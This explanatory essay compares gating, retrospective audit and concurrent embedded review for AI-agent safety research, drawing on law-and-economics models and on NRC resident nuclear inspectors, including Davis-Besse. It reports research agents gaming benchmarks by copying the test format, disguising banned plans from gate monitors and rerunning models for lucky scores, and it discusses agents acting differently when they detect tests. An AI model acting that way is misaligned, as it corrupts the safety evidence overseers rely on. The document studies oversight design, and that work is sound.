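# Concurrent embedded review of AI-generated safety research

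## What it means to review research before, during and after the work

In concurrent embedded review, outsiders work inside an organisation and examine its research while it is under way. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have long stationed people at the sites they oversee. In 2026 the idea reached the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), where AI systems now do a growing share of the research, including safety research on the companies' own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its competitor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has pledged something similar.

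Such review competes with two older habits, approving work before it goes ahead and auditing it once it is finished.

### Safety research by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It searches the web, writes and runs programs, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours without a person involved. Much safety research suits agents because it follows a loop. A researcher picks an unwanted behaviour, such as sycophancy (a model's habit of giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), changes the model's training, measures whether the behaviour has become rarer, and repeats. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that runs this loop with minimal human intervention.

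Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built a larger version. Four agents first survey the literature on one unwanted behaviour. Five more then work on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method, describes it in a short paper before any result exists, trains a small model for about 30 minutes, and sends the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents produced 1,601 methods across ten behaviours. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the human experts whose ideas served as a comparison were paid $150 an hour. The top method for each behaviour beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

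Most of this concerned small models, but one trial came closer to a commercial product. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In around 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to the ten behaviours they measured. The trial still shows how an agent's fix could get into a model that people use.

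### How one bad fix spreads

In an invented example, a company called Tarnbrook uses AI agents to propose, test and write up fixes for unwanted behaviour in its models. One agent works on sycophancy. It generates several thousand practice conversations in which the assistant sticks to a correct answer under pressure, trains the current model on them, and reports that the sycophancy score has improved by half. The numbers in the report are accurate, but the agent wrote the conversations in the same format as the test, and the model has learned to stand firm only in conversations with that format. Tarnbrook's staff include the fix in the next model's training, then use that model to run the company's research agents. Those agents tend to find the result a human lead hints that she expects.

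The fault is realistic. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of their 1,601 runs, and in ten of those 39 the agent had built training data that copied the format of the benchmark (a standard scored test).

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe the worry in general form in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They picture a series of agents in which Agent N helps produce the evidence that Agent N+1 is safe to deploy, and Agent N+1, once deployed, does the same for Agent N+2. A mistake in the evidence about one agent therefore weakens the evidence about later ones. In most sciences later experiments reveal such mistakes, but here the correction may come too late, because the developer may already have relied on the mistaken evidence to deploy a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend.

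They also expect errors in agents' research to be harder to spot than errors in people's. Training rewards agents for output that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately the ones human judges miss. Other mistakes are unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

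This is more an argument about where automation is heading than a finding about its current state, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors in current output are relatively easy to catch. Chen and colleagues consider their own kind of task comparatively safe to automate, since they can use benchmarks fixed in advance to tell whether a fix works. The safety of automating a piece of research therefore depends a good deal on how far it can be scored. Tarnbrook's fix is an intermediate case, because it had a score but the score misled everyone. A company also can't count on catching the problem in the finished model. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

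### Gate, audit, concurrent review

*Gating* is review that must end in approval before anyone may start, continue or use a piece of work. If Tarnbrook gates its research, the sycophancy agent submits its plan and trains nothing until a reviewer approves it.

In a *retrospective audit*, an auditor reviews finished work using its records and results. The Tarnbrook auditor starts after the agent has written its report, and reads the report, the code and whatever training data the company kept.

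*Concurrent review* happens while the work is under way, without each step having to wait for it. The reviewer opens the practice conversations as the agent generates them and asks about their format while the agent continues training.

If a reviewer says nothing, work waits at a gate but continues under concurrent review. This difference also settles a case that might seem to fit two definitions. Suppose Tarnbrook lets its agents finish a fix freely but requires a reviewer's approval before the fix enters the next model. The reviewer reads the same finished records as an auditor would, but she is operating a gate because the company cannot use the fix until she approves it.

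Real projects mix the types. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, an automated monitor reads each method's code before the run and checks, among other things, that it uses no benchmark data. A second monitor compares the code with the agent's short paper. Approval covers only that exact code, so any edit requires a new approval, and the scoring program rejects methods without one. This is a strict form of gating. Afterwards, another monitor scans the full record of every run for cheating, which is retrospective audit.

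The audit was still needed. In eight of the 39 confirmed cases, the agent had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer at the gate. In 26, it had rerun the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. A code check is poorly suited to catching these reruns, because the violation is the repetition and the code stays the same.

American health insurers divide their checks on medical care, called utilisation review, in much the same way. Suppose a patient plans to have a knee replaced. Her insurer may ask before the operation whether she needs it, during her stay whether she still needs to be in hospital, and after she has gone home whether the care on the bill was necessary. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, calls these stages prior authorisation, concurrent review and retrospective review. The Arizona Legislature's *20-2503. Utilization review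 standards* lists all three as "prospective, concurrent and retrospective utilization review". Minnesota Statutes' *62M.02 Definitions* (2025) places prospective review before an inpatient stay and concurrent review "during an enrollee's hospital stay or course of treatment". The reviewer must be someone other than the professional in charge of the treatment.

The flaw in the parallel is useful because it shows that a review can be called "concurrent" and still work by repeated permission. Minnesota treats concurrent review as another name for "continued stay review", and an insurer's authorisation can cover an "extension of stay". If the insurer authorises three days and then considers two more, the hospital needs approval again at the end of each period, at least for payment.

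### What the word "embedded" runs together

"Embedded" suggests a reviewer who is on site, watches the work as it happens, and has some say over it. A review arrangement can have any one of these features without the others.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. The evaluators typically work in the developer's offices, though in theory they could work remotely. The definition doesn't specify timing. Charnock and colleagues treat duration and timing as separate design choices, with options ranging from a fixed visit after some event to a continuous presence, which they recommend. An embedded review can therefore be retrospective. In the summer of 2026, for example, METR and Redwood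 Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in a past incident.

An embedded reviewer is an outsider who works inside the organisation under review and has standing access to its people, records and systems. A visitor who has a desk there but must request each document lacks standing access, and so is not an embedded reviewer. Employee-level access is a stronger condition, under which the reviewer can use internal tools and documents and consult staff roughly as an employee in a comparable role can.

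People already disagree about what counts as embedded review. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors for what it called embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but objected that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

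A reviewer may only be able to advise the researchers, or may also have the power to report problems to managers, a board or a government body, to publish findings, or to halt the work, which is called stop authority. The New Hampshire General Court's definition of utilisation review covers both "recommending or determining" whether an insurer should pay, so the same check at the same point may either bind the insurer or only inform it. More access does not necessarily give a reviewer more power. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluator, and that the second and third have similar rights to publish although only the third has employee-like access.

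Stop authority is easy to confuse with a gate. If Tarnbrook's concurrent reviewer has the power to halt a training run, the run continues unless she notices a problem and speaks up, whereas at a gate the work waits for her response. A tired or overloaded reviewer is therefore a safety risk if she has only stop authority, but at a gate she delays the research.

### Four hard cases

A drug regulator who reads trial data remotely as they arrive, as in the rolling review of vaccines, does concurrent review without being embedded, even if the final licence is a gate. An inspector who lives beside a nuclear plant does embedded, concurrent review because she works in the plant every day. An outside team that spends eleven weeks in a company studying the past year performs a retrospective audit. The team is embedded only if it can go directly to people and systems instead of waiting for the company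 to hand over data. A project that needs a reviewer's approval every week is gated, wherever the reviewer sits, because the work stops at each approval point until she agrees.

The eleven-week case is modelled on METR's 2026 study of the pace of research at Anthropic. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the study separate from the company's embedded evaluators.

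The weekly approval point is the hardest of the four, since a company could just as well make it daily or hourly. If a team works for a time *w* between gates and waits for a time *r* during each review, it loses a share *r*/(*w* + *r*) of its time. When each review takes one day, the team loses a sixth of its time with five working days between gates, and half with one. More frequent gates let the reviewer know nearly as much as someone who watches the work continuously, as in concurrent review, but they differ more from concurrent review in how long the team waits.

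An approval gate is nearly the same as concurrent review with stop authority when the team doesn't have to wait for the reviewer. If the team may continue while a decision is pending and undo the work if the answer is no, the company has concurrent review with stop authority, whatever it calls the approval point. If the team avoids waiting because the reviewer answers before the next step would have begun anyway, a small difference remains, because the work still stops if the reviewer drops out.

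Gates can come close together. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, five agents working for up to 48 hours produced roughly 150 scored methods per behaviour, so each agent passed a gate about every hour and a half. Automated monitors made that pace workable. If a person had spent an hour on each approval, the agents would have been idle for more than a third of the time, even with one reviewer per agent.

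## When review during the work beats approval beforehand or audit afterwards

Concurrent review takes up money and attention, so a company needs a reason to prefer it to a gate or an audit. The case for it has four premises:

1. Some errors show in the process but in neither the plan nor the final report.
2. Errors cost less to correct early.
3. The reviewer finds them soon enough for that to matter.
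4. Someone acts on the finding.

All four are open to dispute, and they hold much better for some research than for other research.

### Errors that only the process shows

A reviewer who read the plan of Tarnbrook's sycophancy agent beforehand would have had little reason to reject it, and the score in the agent's final report was accurate. The fault was visible only in the practice conversations, where anyone could have noticed it by comparing a few of them with the test.

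Segerson (1986), in *Risk-Sharing in the Design of Environmental Policy*, made a similar distinction for hazardous waste. An official can easily inspect a landfill's design, but the care workers take with the waste each day is much harder to observe, so rules about it are generally unenforceable.

But AI agents leave better records than landfill workers do. A company can log everything an agent reads, writes and runs, and an auditor can read the log later. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the monitor that looked for cheating used records like these. If the log is complete, an auditor can see whatever a concurrent reviewer could have seen.

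This objection is largely right, and it narrows the premise. The premise still counts against approval gates, because there is no process to examine at the time of approval. It counts against audits only where the log is incomplete. An auditor who arrives months later is too late to ask a human lead why she dropped an experiment while she still remembers, or to request one more test before the company replaces the model. The company also decides which records to keep. Where the records are complete, concurrent review is better than an audit mainly because it happens earlier.

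### What a late correction costs

If a reviewer opens Tarnbrook's conversations on the second day, the agent can simply rewrite them. But once the fix is part of the next model, the company has to retrain that model and recheck whatever its research agents have produced with it.

It could be cheaper to let the agents finish, audit the result and start again if it is bad, because automated research costs little to repeat. At the $4 an hour per agent that Chen and colleagues reported, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than one of the study's human experts would earn in an eight-hour day. Interruptions also waste effort, since unfinished work is full of faults that its author would have fixed anyway.

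But the $960 covers only repeating the research, not the consequences of what the company did because it believed the result. In the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the most harmful step is deploying a model on mistaken evidence. Correcting errors early therefore matters most when people use results quickly. Tarnbrook could limit the harm from errors found late by requiring approval before anyone uses a fix, but this would delay every fix.

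### Finding the error in time

A reviewer who is present during the work may still miss errors, and this kind of review can be expensive. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, imagines a state putting a police officer in every car to stop the driver from speeding or making improper turns. The officer is in effect a concurrent reviewer with stop authority. Shavell calls the scheme "absurdly expensive" and says penalties for bad driving are far cheaper.

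Research agents make the problem worse in one respect, because they can produce work faster than a person can read it. An embedded reviewer who falls a month behind is doing an audit instead of reviewing work in progress.

Every driver needs a separate officer, but one reviewer can sample the work of many agents, starting with the results that others are about to use. Unlike the officer, she can also respond after some delay. The length of the delay depends on the volume and difficulty of the work. How much delay is acceptable depends on how serious the error would be.

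### Acting on the finding

Work continues by default under concurrent review, so a finding changes nothing until someone acts on it. A reviewer who can only advise might notice the format of Tarnbrook's conversations on the second day and write to the human lead, yet the fix could still go into the model. Bank supervisors have also made findings that nobody acted on.

Early findings may be easier to dismiss than late ones, because there is less evidence for them and the lead can answer that the finished work will settle the question.

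The authority to stop work helps if the reviewer is willing to use it. A company could also agree that nobody may use a result while the reviewer has an open objection to it. But neither power is enough without timely information. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) observe in *Regulation with Experimentation* that surveillance of medicines after approval is difficult, which prevents the regulator from ordering timely withdrawals.

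Even a reviewer who can only advise leaves a dated record that managers knew about a problem. That record gives the managers a reason to act if they expect someone to hold them accountable later.

### Rules beforehand and penalties afterwards

Economists have studied the related question of whether the state should set rules for a dangerous activity in advance or make people pay for the harm they cause. Donald Wittman described this in 1977 as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used driving as an example in a passage quoted in *The Rationale for Regulation*. A speed limit regulates an input into accidents, while liability for negligent accidents sets a price on the output.

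Shavell (1983) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. He favors liability when the people running an activity know more about its risks than the regulator does, and regulation when those people could not pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued. The fourth consideration is administrative cost. On this basis, he finds it sensible that societies leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

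The mathematics is in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A firm spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants the firm to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under liability, the firm instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident and *y* is the firm's assets. Suppose a firm with assets of $10 million could do $100 million of harm and expects a lawsuit half the time. It will take as much care as if the harm were $5 million.

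A regulator could require more care, but in the model he doesn't know how dangerous each firm is. He sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Combining the standard with liability is often best. The standard then sets a minimum level of care for every firm, and liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. Because liability also makes firms take care, the regulator can set the standard lower than he would if it were his only tool.

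Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) reached a similar result from different assumptions in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 1990. They assume that victims always sue and firms can always pay, but that a firm doesn't know how much care a court will demand. Extra care reduces both the harm the firm may have to pay for and the chance that the court will find it negligent. If the court's standard is very uncertain, a little more care barely changes that chance, so the firm takes too little. If the standard is almost certain, a little more care puts the firm safely above it, so the firm takes too much. A minimum safety rule helps in the first case and makes things worse in the second. Where a rule helps, the regulator should again set it below the level that would be right without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998),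 in a comment on the paper, treated part of this as a conjecture and set out to complete the argument.

Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with a very uncertain legal standard. AI safety research looks similar today, since few people could say what a court would count as adequate checking of an agent's work. If the analogy holds, the prospect of being sued would not make AI companies careful enough, and some approval beforehand would help. But uncertainty about how courts would rule may also put people off useful activity altogether. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give this as a reason to gather information and set safety standards in advance.

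None of these papers is about review during the work, so applying them to it requires some care. Liability changes a firm's incentives, whereas an audit produces information and deters people only if it could lead to a penalty.

Shavell's later book chapter comes closer, because it includes a stage after a person acts but before any harm occurs. For example, a city can fine a hotel for having no sprinklers whether or not there is a fire. Penalties at this stage work on people who couldn't pay for the harm itself. In Shavell's example, a person gains 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty imposed only when harm occurs deters him if he has assets of at least 500. If the penalty is certain to follow the act, assets of 50 are enough. However, someone has to observe the act, and in research a concurrent reviewer could do this.

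The person in Shavell's model acts only once. Shavell acknowledges that people may take several steps, such as brandishing a gun and then firing it, but expects the analysis to come out much the same. A research project, however, has hundreds of steps, and a mistake in one of them can spoil all the rest. A concurrent reviewer offers the chance to correct the mistake partway through, which a model with a single act can't represent.

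Segerson's model has a different gap in that it treats what an authority can observe as fixed. She divides a polluter's precautions into those an authority can observe at reasonable cost and those it can't, and concludes that some liability is needed wherever the hidden ones matter. Placing a reviewer inside the organisation can change that division by letting the authority see some of the daily handling as well as the design.

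In Henry and colleagues' model, information arrives over time. A firm tests a product until the evidence is good enough to introduce it or bad enough to give up. More evidence arrives after the introduction, and the firm or a regulator withdraws the product if that evidence is bad enough. But this later evidence arrives at no direct cost, and the only choice is whether to keep or withdraw the product. The model doesn't let anyone choose how closely to watch the product or repair it while it stays in use.

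### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation can include the missing pieces. All its numbers are invented, so it can show which quantities matter but not which arrangement a real company should choose.

A project lasts 40 days, and each day of delay loses 1 unit. A serious error has a 0.2 chance of entering at the start. If it does, each day of work built on the error loses 5 units until someone finds it.

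Suppose the company uses a gate that delays the project by 20 days. The reviewer catches half of the errors, and the other half surface after 80 days, when the project is long over and others have relied on it. The expected loss is 20 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 × 5 = 60. With an audit alone there is no delay, but every error lasts for 80 days, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 80 × 5 = 80. Under concurrent review, overhead such as staff time for answering questions adds 4 units, and the reviewer finds every error after 5 days. The expected loss is 4 + 0.2 × 5 × 5 = 9.

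| Arrangement | Delay or overhead | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Audit alone | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Concurrent review | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Concurrent review wins easily because the assumptions favor it, most importantly the assumed detection delay. Each extra day of delay adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit to the expected cost, so a delay of *d* days gives an expected cost of 4 + *d*. Concurrent review loses its advantage over the gate at 56 days and over the audit at 76.

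The 56-day limit is longer than the project because the invented gate adds half the project's length in waiting and still misses half the errors. With a gate that took one day and caught 95% of errors, the expected loss would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 80 × 5 = 5 days, less than with concurrent review. Fast automated checks, like those Chen and colleagues ran before each experiment, might come close to that performance for errors visible in the code.

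Another assumption in the model is that the reviewer finds every error and the company always corrects it. If this happens for only a share *f* of errors, and the rest last for 80 days as before, the total for concurrent review is 84 − 75*f*, which is worse than the gate's if *f* is below 32%. The share can be close to that even when each step usually succeeds. If 70% of errors show in the process, the reviewer notices 70% of those, and the company acts on 70% of what she reports, *f* is about 34% and the total is 58, barely better than the gate's.

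False alarms would also add delay. If the reviewer's mistaken objections held up the project for 51 days, concurrent review would lose its original advantage over the gate. Audit is the best option when serious errors are rare. With the other numbers unchanged, it beats concurrent review if fewer than about one project in a hundred contains such an error.

### Losses that nobody can undo

The errors discussed so far cause more harm each day until someone finds them. Other errors do all their damage at once. For example, an agent might send confidential data to an outside computer, and discovering this later would not bring the data back.

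Let *R* be an irreversible loss that occurs at the moment of the error. The reviewer at the gate prevents half of these losses by catching half of the errors before work begins, while the concurrent reviewer prevents none, however quickly she finds the error. The expected loss is now 60 + 0.1*R* with the gate and 9 + 0.2*R* with concurrent review, so the gate's is lower once *R* exceeds 510. That threshold equals the loss from 102 days of work built on an ordinary error.

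A company can also use both the gate and concurrent review. It then has both the delay and the overhead, but the concurrent reviewer finds after 5 days the errors that got through the gate. The total is 20 + 4 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 × 5 + 0.1*R*, or 26.5 + 0.1*R*. This is lower than the total for the gate alone at any *R*, and lower than the total for concurrent review alone once *R* exceeds 175. That threshold falls if the company gates only the steps at which the loss could happen, because less of the project waits.

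The company's best choice may differ from society's. Suppose that *R* is 1,000, but the company can lose no more than its assets of 400. The gate would then cost the company 100 and concurrent review 89, so between the two it would choose concurrent review. Counting the whole loss, however, the gate costs 160 and concurrent review 209. Shavell found the same problem with liability. It is a reason not to leave the choice of review to the company alone when an error could do more damage than the company could pay for.

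The limit of 510 holds only if the loss occurs at the same moment as the error. Many serious losses come later. If an error in a safety test causes harm only when the company releases the model a month later, a reviewer who finds the error after 5 days can still prevent the harm, provided someone stops the release.

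## What constant presence reveals and misses: resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the 1970s. These resident inspectors work inside the plant with access much like an employee's, so they are embedded reviewers. Their record gives some evidence on whether a reviewer who is present every day notices serious errors, and whether anyone acts when she does.

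### From visits to residence

Before the resident inspector programme, inspectors travelled to plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working* (1979), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A two-year trial began in June 1974, with two inspectors placed where they could cover four plants between them. The NRC's commissioners adopted the idea in 1977. Twenty inspectors took up posts at plants in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

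The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 first slowed the resident inspector programme and then enlarged it. The NRC had wanted 49 inspectors on site by the end of that September but had only 40, partly because it had diverted staff to the accident. It then decided to place one inspector per reactor at sites with several reactors and two at sites with one, and planned for 157 residents by the end of fiscal 1980. By 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors.

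After the accident the NRC also wanted inspectors to check more for themselves. They were to watch routine maintenance for faults such as the wrong lubricant, and to search control panels for unauthorised jumpers, which are wires that bypass part of a circuit. Visiting teams would periodically examine the whole plant in depth, so even at this early stage the NRC did not rely on constant presence alone.

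### A resident's work

On a typical day, according to the NRC, residents visit the control room, read the operators' log, walk through the plant, observe tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns. Suppose a resident reads in the log that a backup pump vibrated during an overnight test. She looks at the pump and watches any repeat of the test. She then checks whether staff have entered the vibration in the corrective action programme, the plant's system for recording problems and tracking repairs. Later she returns to see whether the repair worked.

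She can't follow up everything like this, so she samples what the NRC's baseline inspection programme specifies. The programme dates from 2000 and applies to every plant. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a staff proposal to shorten the programme, describes how it works. Each procedure sets a range for the number of samples, such as 16 to 24 for fire protection. Specialists from the regional offices cover subjects such as engineering and radiation protection.

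If the vibration came from a mistake by the plant, the resident considers whether the problem is more than minor. The plant has to correct even a minor problem, but the inspection report need not mention it. A more serious problem becomes a finding, which the NRC rates by colour. Green means very low safety significance and white means low (Crowell, *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*), and the vast majority of findings are green. Yellow and red mark more serious findings. A white finding is unusual enough to affect a plant's standing. Only five of the country's 95 reactors missed the top performance category for 2025, and they had just one or two items of low significance to resolve (Nuclear Engineering International, *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*).

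In the ten years that King reviewed, inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure for checking the plants' own problem reports, more than under any other procedure. Twelve were white, and none of those came from the team inspection that took place every two years. King concludes that inspectors are more likely to find significant problems during daily inspections and when they follow up selected issues. This favours frequent review over an occasional audit, although the comparison is unfair to the teams, which had far less time at each plant.

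### Access, tenure and powers

A US federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, gives the residents their right of access. It requires the plant's owner to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*). AI companies now describe their evaluators' access in similar terms. Inspectors must first identify themselves and comply with the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. The owner must also make sure that employees and contractors don't tell others that an inspector has arrived or is present, unless the inspector asks them to. The regulation also covers the inspector's office, for which it suggests 250 square feet (CustomsMobile's copy of the rule).

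Giving inspectors access equivalent to that of employees can also limit them, because employees may need training before they can enter parts of a plant. An NRC lawyer stressed the word "equivalent" when he advised on plants that required such training (Bachmann (1980), in *Inspector Access to Facilities*).

Each plant has at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC had about 150 at the end of 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. To guard against regulatory capture, it limits them to seven years at one plant and discourages them from socialising with plant employees.

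A resident inspector who finds a serious problem tells the plant's operators and her own managers, and the NRC then considers enforcement. She cannot order a shutdown herself and can only supply evidence for the NRC to order one.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a deep cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue in the US commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island. The plant had resident inspectors the whole time the cavity was forming.

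The cooling water in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the reactor. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the reactor's lid, known as the vessel head. If a nozzle cracks, water can seep out and evaporate. The acid stays behind and, according to the NRC, can corrode the steel under the right conditions.

In 1993, the industry had concluded that extensive corrosion was unlikely because someone would detect a leaking nozzle before the acid did much damage, and the NRC had agreed. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC booklet on the lessons of the case, notes that the event contradicted this conclusion.

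The leak could have been detected in April 2000, when the plant shut down to refuel. GAO's report includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel head that a resident inspector saw during this shutdown. Yet the corrosion went unrecognised for almost two more years. The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, examined its oversight of the shutdown. NRC management acknowledged an "institutional failure" in its reply, according to *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004).

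The resident's access brought the evidence to an inspector, but it was misinterpreted. The 1993 conclusion depended on someone recognising a leak early, yet it may have made that harder, because people who believed it had less reason to treat deposits on the head as a sign of serious damage.

Before the next refuelling, NRC staff suspected cracked nozzles and the agency prepared an order to shut the plant down. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep it running until the end of March 2002. The agency shelved the order and accepted a shutdown on 16 February, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS. The Inspector General found that staff had let the company delay its inspection by about six weeks, largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost it. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised the Inspector General's report, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear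 Plant*.

When the plant finally inspected the head, it found three cracked nozzles. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the acid had eaten through steel normally 165 mm thick, leaving only a 6.35 mm stainless steel lining.

An earlier shutdown would have led to the discovery about six weeks sooner, while recognising the corrosion in April 2000 could have led to it almost two years sooner. Stop authority was of no use for most of that time because nobody at the NRC had understood that there was a reason to use it.

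The company also withheld information from the government. It received a record $34 million in fines for doing so, and courts convicted two former employees, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy acted appropriately over Davis-Besse event, NRC says* (2010). Even an inspector with an employee's access depends partly on what employees tell her. But concealment can't fully explain the failure, given what the resident saw in 2000.

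The NRC set up a task force to draw lessons, and its inspectors paid particular attention to FirstEnergy's safety culture. In 2009 the NRC was satisfied that the company had fixed its organisational problems. In 2010 cracks appeared in the nozzles of a later vessel head, but far less acid had leaked this time, and the NRC found no evidence of a cover-up.

### Conduct when nobody is watching

Workers may take more care while an inspector is watching. If so, the rest of their work is worse than her observations suggest. Suppose maintenance workers skip a required step in 2% of jobs when an inspector is present and in 10% otherwise, and inspectors watch 5% of jobs. The inspectors would record a rate of 2%, but the rate across all jobs would be 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%. Their presence would have lowered the overall rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

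A nuclear plant runs day and night, so most of its work happens without an inspector watching. Until the recent cuts, the baseline programme took about 2,018 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors. Even if no two inspectors had ever worked at the same time, those hours would have covered only 23% of the year. The two resident inspectors are also on site outside those hours, but they can't watch the whole plant.

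The ban on announcing inspectors makes it harder for workers to change their behaviour just before one arrives. Residents also sometimes inspect at night and at weekends. Most usefully, they can check the traces that earlier work has left. An unauthorised jumper stays in the panel until someone removes it, and a pump filled with the wrong lubricant still contains it the next morning. If work leaves a trace and workers expect an inspector to look for it, they have a reason to be careful even when no inspector is present.

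The strength of this effect at nuclear plants is hard to measure. The 2020 pandemic allows a rough comparison because it disrupted inspections. King attributes that year's low number of green findings to the disruption, and the later rise to the recovery from it. Findings that came to light through their effect on equipment or operations rose less than those that inspectors identified. The number of recorded problems evidently depends on how much inspectors look. This doesn't show whether workers became less careful in 2020, because a careless repair might cause no failure for years, and the NRC had also been changing how inspectors decided which problems were minor.

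AI research is easier to observe in this respect because complete logs leave no period of work unobserved. But an agent that can tell which runs are tests might still behave differently in them.

### Fewer inspection hours in 2026

Since 2025 the NRC has been cutting inspections. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law to speed the deployment of nuclear energy, had required it to look for improvements in its oversight. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. That July, inspectors began taking the minimum number of samples each procedure allowed instead of an average number. King's proposal of February 2026 went much further. Together with the earlier changes and a separate plan for security inspections, it would cut baseline inspection by 38%.

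| Area of inspection | Hours per site per year before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem reports, performance indicators and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved the revision with changes on 25 March 2026. Every plant keeps at least two residents. King's plan reduced the residents' own baseline work by a net 232 hours a year per site and had them take over some work from regional inspectors.

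The main argument for the cuts is that plants have become safer. King reports that the yearly number of accident precursors (events or faults that could have led to a serious accident) has fallen by about 60% in 25 years. Sudden reactor shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the programme's first five years. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* adds that inspections in some areas took many hours and produced very few findings or safety benefits.

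But plants improved while inspectors were spending those hours there, so the record might mean either that plants now need less inspection or that inspection was helping to keep them safe. Crowell also objects that King compares today's hours with those of 2000, although hours later peaked near 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012. A low number of serious findings is ambiguous too. Another commissioner argues that engineering inspections look for equipment that is close to failing, so most of their findings will have very low significance even when the inspections are useful (Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*).

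The sharpest disagreement was over the team inspection of plants' problem reports. King wanted to end it as a routine inspection, partly because it had produced none of the twelve white findings. Crowell replied that its purpose was to judge whether a plant's own system for finding and correcting problems worked, and that inspectors from outside the site should make that judgment. Marzano feared that several changes at once could turn a proactive process into a reactive one. Crowell and Marzano both voted for the revision but wanted to keep a smaller team inspection.

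*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the Commission did keep it, but only every three years and with two fewer inspectors. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes*, it takes 35 hours a year. The Commission also moved the 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years, although Crowell had called yearly contact essential. If everything else stayed as King proposed, these two decisions would leave about 1,160 hours a year, a cut of 42%. The NRC (2026) announced a cut of 38%.

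The revision also raises the threshold for a finding. A resident might once have recorded the vibrating pump as a green finding. Under the new criteria, a loss of safety margin is minor as long as the pump can still do its job. The plant must still repair it, but the public inspection report may not mention the problem. Marzano therefore wanted those reports to include the plant's follow-up on such problems.

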